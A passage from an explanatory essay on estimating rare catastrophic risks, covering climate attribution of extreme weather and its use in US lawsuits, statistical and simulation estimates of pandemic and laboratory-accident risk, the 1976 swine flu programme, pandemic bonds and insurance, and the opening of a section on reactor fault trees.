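Researchers first define the event, for example as a day on which a region's average temperature reaches 40°C. They then estimate p1, the probability of an event at least that extreme in one year of today's climate, and p0, its probability in a counterfactual climate modelled without human-caused warming.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate p0 in two ways. They run climate models without human emissions. They also fit a statistical curve to past weather, let it shift with the global temperature, and move it back to the temperature of the late 1800s. They compare each model with observed weather, drop the models that perform badly, and combine the remaining results. Finally, they report the probability ratio, p1/p0, and sometimes the fraction of attributable risk:

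FAR = 1 − p0/p1

Suppose a flood has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year without warming and 1 in 100 with it. The probability ratio is 10 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.9. In 10,000 years of today's climate, one would expect 100 such floods instead of 10, so warming accounts for 90 of every 100. Allen would have charged emitters for 90% of the damage. (The formula is the same as the one for the excess fraction of disease among people exposed to a chemical.)

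Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2016) showed that, under certain assumptions, the fraction is the probability that warming was necessary for the event. A high fraction does not mean that warming was sufficient. The probability that it was sufficient is (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0), which is only about 0.9% in this example. Warming is probably to blame for the flood that happened, but it would not have caused one in a typical year.

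Stott, Stone and Allen published the first estimate of this kind in 2004, for the European summer of 2003, when heat killed tens of thousands of people. They estimated the probability of a summer at least 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Since 1851, only the summer of 2003 had been that hot. It exceeded the threshold, and using the lower figure made the estimate less dependent on that one year. Their best estimate was that human influence had quadrupled the risk of such a summer, and they were more than 90% confident that it had at least doubled the risk.

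The ratio p1/p0 becomes unstable when p0, the probability without human influence, is tiny. For the summer 2011 heat in the central United States, *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) estimates that p1, the probability with human influence, was 3.2% and p0 was about 1 in 67 million, a ratio of roughly 2 million. No model is reliable enough to support such a figure, so the paper reports only that human influence raised the chance at least 16-fold. The fraction of attributable risk differs much less, because it is already 94% at a ratio of 16 and nearly 100% at 2 million.

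### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, heat in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke local records by several degrees. The village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, the highest temperature recorded in Canada. The heat killed roughly 900 people across the region. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, defined the event as the hottest day of the year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. That average reached 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C in data going back to 1950.

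To estimate p1, Philip and colleagues had to describe the tail of the distribution, which holds the rarest and largest events. They used a standard family of curves for yearly maximums. Some of these curves have an upper limit and others continue indefinitely, and the choice depends on which best fits the data. Researchers normally leave out the event under study because they chose it for being extreme, so including it would make such events look too common. Philip and colleagues tried three ways of handling it.

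| Data behind the curve | How often to expect such heat in the climate of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Years up to 2020 | Never (the upper limit is about 35.5°C) |
| Years up to 2020, rejecting curves that make the 2021 heat impossible | Once in 10,000 years or less often |
| All years, including 2021 | About once in 1,000 years, and at most once in 100 |

"Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the ..." considered several ways to fit a statistical curve to temperature records. The researchers found none fully satisfactory and chose the curve that included 2021. It gave a probability ratio of 390, with a 95% range from 3.2 to infinity. They replaced infinite ratios with 10,000 so that they could take an average. After adding results from 21 climate models, they concluded that warming had made the heatwave at least 150 times as likely and about 2°C hotter,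 and that it would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused climate change.

The claim that warming made the heatwave more likely is better supported than any estimate of how rare the heatwave was. Even a probability ratio of 3.2 gives a fraction of attributable risk of 69%. But all these figures assume that the heatwave was an extreme case of ordinary hot weather. Philip and colleagues acknowledge that it might have been a different kind of event, for example because feedbacks amplified the heat, in which case the method would not work.

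McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, tested the standard method on simulated weather. They picked 351 places in a climate model that had similar weather statistics to the Pacific Northwest and eventually had an extreme heatwave. For each place, they fitted the usual curve to about 71 years of weather without that heatwave. In 64% of the places, the curve gave the heatwave a probability of zero, even though the model had produced it. US judges ask for a method's error rate under *Daubert*, and this 64% is an error rate for using a curve fitted to a short record to judge whether events this extreme can happen at all.

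Their own estimate, from thousands of simulated years in places with similar statistics, was about once in 100,000 years. They think the heatwave was most likely bad luck, because the world has so much weather that some of it will be very unusual. They count about 156,000 separate weather events in a century, assuming 30 independent regions and a new weather system each week. This makes the heatwave less surprising, but may not fully explain it. If each of the 30 regions had a 1-in-100,000 chance of such heat each year, the chance of it happening anywhere in a century would be only about 3%. Including other seasons and other kinds of extreme weather raises the chance of some surprise, but the model might still underestimate how often such heatwaves occur.

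Later researchers mostly found the heatwave less exceptional. Malinina and Gillett (2024), in *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, criticised earlier studies for using arbitrary rectangles on the map. For Portland alone, *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a curve with no upper limit and estimates that such a heatwave occurs once in 300 to 1,000 years. The paper presents this as contradicting Philip and colleagues' phrase "virtually impossible", which they used for a world without warming. For Portland in today's climate, they estimated once in 700 years.

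In 2020, an analyst who looked only at Pacific Northwest records would have called 39.7°C impossible. A wider reference class, covering the whole world, would have shown that regions sometimes break their heat records by huge margins. According to CTV News' *Western Canada's 2021 heat waves among most extreme on record, study shows*, British researchers compared heatwaves worldwide by how far each exceeded its region's normal summer heat, and found five since the 1960s that were more extreme than the 2021 one, or about one a decade somewhere on Earth.

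Estimates for future heatwaves are even more uncertain. Philip and colleagues' best estimate is that, if global warming reaches 2°C, what is now a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave would occur every 5 to 10 years. The low end of their range implies about once in 330 years.

### Taking the event as given

Estimates of how much hotter human-caused warming made the 2021 heatwave differ far less than estimates of how rare the heatwave was. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) compares the 2°C estimate from Philip and colleagues with an estimate of about 1°C from Bercos-Hickey and colleagues, who simulated the heatwave in regional weather models with the human-caused warming removed.

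This is an example of the storyline approach, in which researchers take an event and the weather pattern behind it as given and examine how warming changed the event's severity. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd argued for this approach in 2015 because climate models are good at simulating heat and moisture but much worse at simulating the winds and pressure systems that determine where a storm forms or stalls.

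Storylines and probability ratios can give very different impressions of the same event, even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose the hottest day of the year used to average 30°C, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2°C, and warming has raised the average to 32°C. One year it reaches 36°C. Warming contributed 2 of the 6 degrees above the old average, so a newspaper could report that the heat was mostly natural. But warming has also raised the probability of reaching at least 36°C from 0.13% to 2.3%, a ratio of 17, so another newspaper could report that the heat was almost entirely due to warming.

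The two approaches sometimes disagree. In September 2013 a week of heavy rain flooded Boulder, Colorado. Hoerling and colleagues used a climate model and found that warming had probably made such rain less likely. Trenberth and colleagues replied that the model could not simulate the storm properly and that unusually warm seas had supplied the storm with moisture. In 2017 Pall and colleagues took the large-scale weather pattern as given and estimated that human influence had increased the rainfall by about 30%.

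Supporters of storylines argue that the probabilistic approach guards against false alarms but misses real effects as a result. Its users usually start by assuming that warming had no effect, then look for strong evidence against that assumption. Rare events seldom provide enough. If warming doubles the chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 a year, the expected number of floods in a 70-year record rises from 0.7 to 1.4, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. People then tend to treat the failure to detect an effect as evidence that there was none.

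A storyline study seldom misses an effect on rainfall, because air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming and a given storm will therefore usually drop more rain. The danger is a false alarm, because the researchers do not ask whether warming made the storm itself rarer. For an event that needs a particular weather pattern:

P(event) = P(pattern) × P(event given the pattern)

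Storyline studies estimate only how likely an event is once a given weather pattern is in place. If warming doubles that probability but halves the probability of the pattern, the event is as likely as before, yet the study would report only the increase.

Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2021 that climate scientists demand more proof than civil courts do. They are right that a court should not treat a result as worthless because it falls short of 95% confidence, but the solution is for scientists to report the whole range of uncertainty so that the court can apply its own standard. Which approach is more useful also depends on the decision. A court valuing flood damage needs to know how much warming added to the water's depth, whereas an engineer choosing the height of a flood wall needs to know how often water will reach that height.

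### Tracing damage to named companies

A claimant who can attribute harm to warming still has to connect that warming to a defendant. Source attribution estimates how much of a change in the climate, or of the resulting damage, comes from one emitter's greenhouse gases.

In April 2025 Callahan and Mankin published estimates in *Nature* of the economic losses from extreme heat linked to 111 large fossil fuel producers. They ran a simple climate model with all emissions, then again without one company's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel. They translated the difference in global temperature into changes in each region's five hottest days of the year, then used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate lost income. They estimated that the 111 producers' emissions had cost the world economy $28 trillion through extreme heat between 1991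 and 2020, and that Chevron's share was between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion.

Quilcaille and colleagues, also in *Nature*, examined 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023. They found that warming had made the typical heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times as likely, and that emissions from 180 fossil fuel and cement producers accounted for about half of the increase in heatwave intensity. Depending on the producer, its emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible before industrialisation.

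That last finding is fragile. If the fitted curve has an upper limit just below a heatwave's temperature, a tiny amount of warming can raise the limit above that temperature, changing the event from impossible to possible. McKinnon and Simpson's test shows that such limits are often wrong.

A company's share also depends on the order in which researchers add and remove emitters. In the example of the 36°C day, suppose ten equal companies each caused 0.2°C of the 2°C of warming. Removing one of them from today's world lowers the probability of the event by 21%. Adding one to a world without warming raises the probability by only 2% of today's value. The ten companies together account for 94% of today's probability, but their shares add up to more than 200% by the first method and about 20% by the second. Dividing the total in proportion to emissions avoids this problem, but choosing that method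 is a judgment about fairness, which researchers cannot settle with climate models. The claimant in *Lliuya v. RWE* used a proportional share when he asked RWE for 0.38% of the cost of protecting his house.

Critics also ask why a producer should answer for fuel that other people chose to burn and benefited from. Estimates of the economic losses from heat are uncertain too, as the more than fourfold range for Chevron shows. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a different paper on the economic costs of climate change (mentioned in Schachtman Law's *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual*, 2026). Faulty economic data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected that paper's results. Callahan and Mankin are not responsible for that error, but a court would have good reason to check whether their figures depend as heavily on a few countries.

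### How far the evidence has got in US courts

State and local governments have been suing fossil fuel companies over climate damage for nine years, but none of their cases had reached trial as of September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026). Two lawsuits concern the 2021 heatwave. Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, sued oil companies and others in 2023 over the cost of the heat, and in 2025 a woman whose mother died in Seattle sued over the death. Climate scientists did testify at a 2023 trial in *Held v. Montana*, and the judge accepted their evidence. But the young plaintiffs were defending a right to a healthy environment under the state's constitution, so they did not have to prove what share of a particular disaster any company had caused.

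The most advanced damages case is *Suncor v. Boulder*. The city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, and the parties spent five years arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. A state judge then let many of the claims proceed, according to the Denver Gazette (2025). According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), the claims include nuisance and trespass and rest partly on advertising that allegedly misled the public about climate change.

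On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard arguments on whether federal law rules out such claims and whether the Court has jurisdiction at this stage (Ballotpedia, *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*). Its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar cases continue (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices could therefore end these cases without deciding whether attribution science is sound. The outcome was hard to predict after the hearing (Ford, 2026, *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*).

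If the cases continue, claims about deception will need a different counterfactual from the usual one. Attribution researchers compare today's world with one that lacks a company's emissions. A claimant who says that a company misled the public has to compare today's world with one in which the company told the truth and people still burned some of its fuel. How much less they would have burned depends on politics and consumer behaviour, and the reduction could be a small fraction of the company's total emissions.

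### Who vouches for the method

Federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, produces the manual with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 and was the first to include a chapter on climate science. The chapter's named authors were Jessica Wentz, an environmental law expert, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, both of Columbia University.

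Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general demanded on 29 January 2026 that the Center withdraw the chapter. They objected to its statement that human activities had "unequivocally warmed the climate" and to its discussion of attribution. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Section of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026), they complained that the chapter placed "a thumb on one side of the scale" in pending lawsuits. The Center removed the chapter on 6 February and announced the removal in a one-sentence letter that gave no reason.

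The National Academies kept the chapter on their website at first. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that in July President Trump ordered officials to look into the Academies' funding. On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down pending an independent review of how they had produced it. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) states that the review is not about "the validity of climate science".

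In Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*, Wentz and Horton reply that scientists and judges reviewed the chapter, and that it discussed which attribution findings were more and less certain. The attorneys general had also complained that the chapter left out dissenters, such as those who wrote the Department of Energy's 2025 climate report. David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not have to include opponents of vaccination.

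The critics' best argument concerns who wrote the chapter. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) describes emails that congressional investigators released in September. The Academies had first invited Michael Burger, a lawyer who represents governments suing oil companies, to be an author, and suggested that he draw on his 2020 article with Wentz and Horton. In March 2023 the Center told him that being an author was inadvisable because of his litigation work. He agreed but kept contributing, in his words, "behind the scenes". Pielke calculates that more than 40% of the text on extreme-event attribution came from the 2020 article, word for word or lightly reworded. A footnote acknowledged that the chapter drew on the article.

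The attorneys general had a weak case against the basic science, because the evidence that people have warmed the planet is overwhelming. Their case against the attribution material was stronger, because the methods are newer and a lawyer for one side had helped with the drafting. According to the emails Pielke quotes, the committee overseeing the manual had warned the authors that attributing harm to specific sources was difficult and that "bias toward various legal positions might inadvertently surface". None of this shows that any passage is wrong, and neither institution named an error when it removed the chapter. Because there was political pressure to remove the chapter, its removal is also poor evidence that the content was flawed.

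DuPont and the residents suing it over PFOA avoided this problem by choosing the C8 Science Panel together. The Center could similarly ask climate scientists whom both sides accept to write the attribution section. For now, as ProPublica points out, federal judges have no official guide to weighing climate evidence, so they will have to rely more on the experts the parties pay.

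## How pandemic risk is estimated from rare outbreaks and laboratory accidents

As with the Pacific Northwest heatwave, the probability of a pandemic worse than any on record depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. Medicine, travel and record-keeping have also changed so much that old epidemics may not be comparable with new ones.

### Fitting a curve to old epidemics

For *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. The 1918 influenza was the most intense, at 5.7 deaths a year per thousand people. Only 182 of the records included both a duration and a death toll, and the researchers treated the rest as small epidemics.

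They then fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme events. It gives the chance that an epidemic, once started, reaches at least intensity i:

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

Here 0.38 is the share of epidemics above a low threshold of 0.001 per thousand, 0.0113 sets the scale, and 1.40 sets how slowly the tail falls. H is about 0.35% for the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, or 1 epidemic in 285.

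An annual probability also depends on how many epidemics start each year. Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic that intense once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and once in 400 years (95% range 332 to 489) at the 2000–2019 rate. Both estimates use the same curve, so they differ only because of the number of epidemics.

The researchers fitted the curve without epidemics after 1945, because vaccines and treatments had begun to cut epidemics short. The 400-year figure therefore combines this century's rate of outbreaks with the medicine of 1945 and earlier. Many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics. But new diseases may also be emerging faster, and if the rate tripled, the 400-year figure would fall to 127 years. The 95% range doesn't account for better medicine or faster emergence, because the researchers calculated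 it only by varying each recorded intensity by up to half.

"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" is most often quoted for its estimate of a 38% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That estimate is for a pandemic with eight times COVID-19's reported death toll, to allow for the deaths that lockdowns and other measures prevented. The paper's estimate for the reported toll itself is once in 59 years, which would make the lifetime chance about 82%.

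### How much depends on the tail

In the tail of this curve, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in intensity therefore adds about twice as much to expected deaths as the one before, and the average would be infinite if the population were unlimited. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo found a similar result in a study of 72 epidemics since 429 BC, from which Taleb (2020) concludes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that nobody should manage pandemic risk by looking at the average.

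*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits the data as well as the power law that Cirillo and Taleb favoured. The log-normal's tail eventually falls faster than the power law's. The table shows how often, under each of the paper's two fitted curves, an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people would reach larger tolls.

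| Deaths | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million or more | 18% | 21% |
| 100 million or more | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion or more | 1.7% | 0.25% |

The curves nearly agree at a million deaths, where there are plenty of data, but differ about sevenfold at a billion deaths, where there are no data.

Corral also points out large gaps in the record. Between 735 and 1485, the only epidemic on the list is the Black Death. If chroniclers wrote down only the great plagues, a smaller share of outbreaks became great plagues than the data suggest. Cirillo and Taleb also tried adjusting old death tolls for the growth of the world's population, and Corral asks why the death toll of the plague of Athens should be scaled by the population of the world rather than that of Greece. His criticism doesn't make the risk negligible, since even under the log-normal curve about 1 epidemic in 60 kills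 more than 100 million people.

Data constrain an estimate less the further it extrapolates beyond them. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur more than once every 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine took a year to arrive. An epidemic that killed half the world's people in a year would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza pandemic.

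### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Another approach is to simulate epidemics, much as insurers' catastrophe models simulate hurricanes. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues do this in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter in a World Bank volume. They draw the features of each outbreak from probability distributions, then simulate its spread through a model of the world's population that includes travel, medical care and government responses. They generate 100,000 versions of next year this way and count how many have deaths above a given level.

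Simulations of influenza and new coronavirus outbreaks give an estimated average of 2.5 million deaths a year. Most years have almost no deaths, and the 1.4% of simulated outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of the total. The estimated chance of a pandemic that kills at least 68 million people is 1% a year.

Their best-known estimate is that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2% to 3% chance of starting each year, which is more than once a century on average. In their tables, however, that probability corresponds to roughly 21 to 35 million deaths, while governments had reported about 6.5 million by the end of 2022. For a pandemic with the reported toll, the tables imply a chance of nearly 5% a year. The true toll was certainly higher. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Anyone estimating the chance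 of "another COVID" therefore has to specify which death count they mean.

The simulations and the fitted curve give fairly similar estimates of how often a pandemic like that of 1918 occurs. Scaled to today's population, the tables of Madhav and colleagues imply one every 200 to 333 years, while Marani and colleagues estimate one every 400 years. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because both methods rely heavily on the same few pandemics. Madhav and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals cover only the randomness of the simulation.

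They call their estimates a lower bound because they leave out pathogens unknown to science, deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents.

### Accidents in laboratories

In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made a dangerous bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such work, often called gain-of-function research, could start the pandemic it was meant to help prevent. The risk is a product of three factors:

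P(pandemic per laboratory-year) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection leaves the laboratory) × P(it then spreads widely)

In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the first factor from US laboratories working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years gave an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. They combined the other two factors into a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying this chance by the infection rate gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so they were far less certain about its severity than about its probability.

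Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu experiments, started from the same data. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, he allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory and calculated a rate of one pandemic every 33 billion years.

The US government commissioned a third assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that Gryphon was measuring how much the modified viruses changed the risk compared with natural ones. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) later wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that too much data was missing to measure the absolute risk. Others still drew absolute figures from Gryphon's work,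 and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives its range as 0.002% to 0.1% a year for all such research in the United States.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of causing a pandemic, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Gryphon | All US laboratories doing this research | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | His own research | 1 in 33 billion |

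If ten US laboratories did this work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply a national risk of 0.1% to 1%, ten to fifty times Gryphon's range. Fouchier's figure is at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The estimates differ mainly because of their assumptions about how well safeguards prevent infections and keep an infected worker away from other people.

Safeguards can make one laboratory much safer than average. But lowering a risk by a factor of a million takes about six safeguards that each stop nine failures in ten and fail independently of one another. A worker's unnoticed infection may get past several at once. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's precautions add nothing, so that his laboratory has the risk at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

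The accident record can't establish how likely a laboratory infection is to spread. US laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous pathogens from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which spread to anyone else. With so few infections, the chance of spread from each could still be as high as about 24%, and most of the eleven involved bacteria that rarely pass between people. Viruses that do pass between people have also escaped. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists a smallpox outbreak linked to a British laboratory in the 1970s and three laboratory-associated SARS outbreaks in 2003 and 2004. Many virologists also suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because its virus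 closely matched strains from around 1950.

Small risks per laboratory also add up. The same paper counts 14 laboratories that were modifying bird flu in this way as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, these laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic over ten years.

US policy has changed several times without resolving the dispute. In October 2014 the government paused funding for this research on influenza, SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016). In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began to review whether each proposal's benefits justified its risks. In May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and some other countries, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. None of these decisions set a maximum acceptable probability.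 By 2025 many American officials believed that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, though scientists still dispute this. That belief probably influenced policy more than any of the calculations.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen soldiers fell ill and up to 500 caught the virus, but investigators found no human outbreak elsewhere. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the US health secretary requested afterwards, traced how officials responded.

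When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Nobody gave a figure aloud, because they regarded their estimates as personal judgements and not science. Three days later David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official answered "unknown". Mathews then told the White House budget director that, according to projections, "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

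Within five days, officials were treating a small chance as a certainty and had merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500, and a million possible deaths would mean 400 expected deaths. If each had a 20% chance, the expected toll was 40,000. Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. With the 2% chances, that would cost over $300,000 per expected death even if the vaccine prevented all of them, but with the 20% chances it was an obvious bargain.

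Sencer also treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Manufacturers had to order eggs for growing the vaccine within about two weeks, but officials could have decided later whether to inject it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make officials stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff did have a serious objection to waiting, which was that air travellers might spread the flu faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

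President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March. By July no new cases had appeared anywhere, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week. Officials had no initial estimate that they could revise downwards. When Ford asked whether anything had changed, his chief health official replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown.

By then the programme had stalled because insurers would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers. A court had recently made one manufacturer pay $200,000 for failing to warn a child's family about a polio vaccine. The insurers worried less about such awards than about the cost of defending groundless lawsuits over 200 million doses, which they had no past experience to help them estimate. Under pressure from Congress, they proposed sharing the risk at a very high price, but could not find enough companies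 to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer.

Congress showed little urgency to help until August, when a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was suspected for a few days, until tests ruled it out on 5 August. But the bill had gained support by then, and Ford signed it a week later. Under the new law, anyone harmed by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could then recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. Insurers agreed to cover negligence and collected $8.5 million in premiums.

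Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials stopped it on 16 December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Later studies estimated the extra risk from the vaccine at about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 300,000 people without a case to exclude a risk that size. The insurers had been right to expect many claims. The government eventually received about 4,000 and paid roughly $90 million.

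The warning may have been reasonable even though the pandemic never came, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. Officials' mistake was in how they used it. In *Reflections*, the book's last chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that experts put numbers on their judgements, so that people who disagree have to explain why. They also recommend making each decision only when its deadline arrives. If experts refuse to give numbers, officials should ask them Alexander's question and write down in advance what evidence would change the plan. Sencer could have had the vaccine made, then waited to begin mass vaccination until there was a second outbreak of a stated size.

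### Bonds and insurance

The World Bank built triggers of this kind into the pandemic bonds it issued in 2017. Investors put up $320 million in return for high interest, which donor governments partly paid. If a pandemic met the trigger conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would send it to poor countries. Derivatives provided another $105 million.

The conditions protected investors against false alarms but delayed payouts. For a coronavirus, the bonds paid out only if at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, deaths had reached set thresholds, including at least 20 in a second country, and cases were still growing. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because it barely spread to other countries.

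COVID-19 met the conditions for a payout only in April 2020, weeks after the WHO had called it a pandemic. The bonds and derivatives paid the maximum for a coronavirus, about $196 million, which the World Bank divided among 64 countries, an average of $3 million each. The Bank dropped plans for a second issue. The bonds showed that investors will accept pandemic risk if a clear rule determines when they lose money. But if the rule requires thousands of deaths first, the money comes too late to help contain an outbreak.

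Ordinary insurers had mostly withdrawn already. Hotels made some large claims over SARS in 2003, and in 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which later wrote the AI exclusions, introduced an exclusion for losses caused by viruses under business-interruption cover, which replaces income when a business has to close. A pandemic closes businesses everywhere at once, like a flood that hits every insured home. In 2018 Munich Re and the broker Marsh began offering special cover for outbreaks, priced with a simulation model, but hardly anyone bought it. The Wimbledon tennis tournament, a rare exception, had paid for pandemic cover for years and reportedly received more than £100 million when it cancelled in 2020.

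Many businesses without special cover claimed anyway. Most American courts rejected their claims, often finding that the virus had not physically damaged the property. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court sided with policyholders on many policies that covered closures due to disease. Insurers then added broader exclusions. Members of Congress proposed a government backstop modelled on the one for terrorism, but it did not pass.

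### Whether the warnings led to preparation

The Week's *A world at risk* reported that in September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the WHO and the World Bank, found governments badly underprepared for a pandemic. Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which spending rises after an outbreak and soon falls again. They blame this partly on a lack of probability estimates.

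Britain's experience with COVID-19 is evidence that estimating pandemic risk is not enough to ensure good preparation. The government had ranked pandemic influenza among the country's gravest risks for over a decade, using scores for likelihood and impact, and had stockpiled antiviral drugs. The official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had taken influenza as the reference class and assumed they could not stop the disease from spreading, so they built little capacity for mass testing and contact tracing.

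South Korea had that capacity largely because of a recent failure. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there, and the government was slow to test for it. It then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests in an emergency. In 2020 they approved the first COVID-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case.

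## How engineers and physicists estimate accidents never seen

Pandemic modellers can extrapolate from a few severe outbreaks, but some risks have no past cases to study. In the early 1970s, engineers had no record of a meltdown in the kind of commercial reactor Americans were building, and particle physicists have no past case to use when they assess whether an experiment could destroy the planet. The engineers estimated the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. The physicists looked for places in nature where equivalent events had already happened, and used the absence of disaster there to set an upper limit on the risk.

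### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once in ten years. Two diesel generators stand by to run the cooling pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. Either one is enough to keep the core cool.

| Grid | Generator A | Generator B | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
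| Fails | Works | Not needed | Core stays cool | 0.099 |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Core stays cool | 0.00099 |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Cooling lost | 0.00001 |

The last row is the product of three failure probabilities:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to its possible causes. It can supply the 1-in-100 figure for each generator:

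- Generator A supplies no power (1%) if any of these is true:
  - it does not start (0.6%)
  - it starts but then stops (0.3%)
  - it is out of service for maintenance (0.1%)

Small probabilities roughly add when any one cause is enough, and probabilities multiply when several things must all fail. Engineers can measure the inputs even if no reactor has ever melted down, because diesel generators also fail in hospitals and ships. Real fault trees are much bigger than this one, and they fit some hazards badly, because a valve can leak without being fully open or closed and a fire can be anything from trivial to disastrous.

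Multiplying the two generators' failure rates is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as bad fuel in a shared tank. Then:

P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

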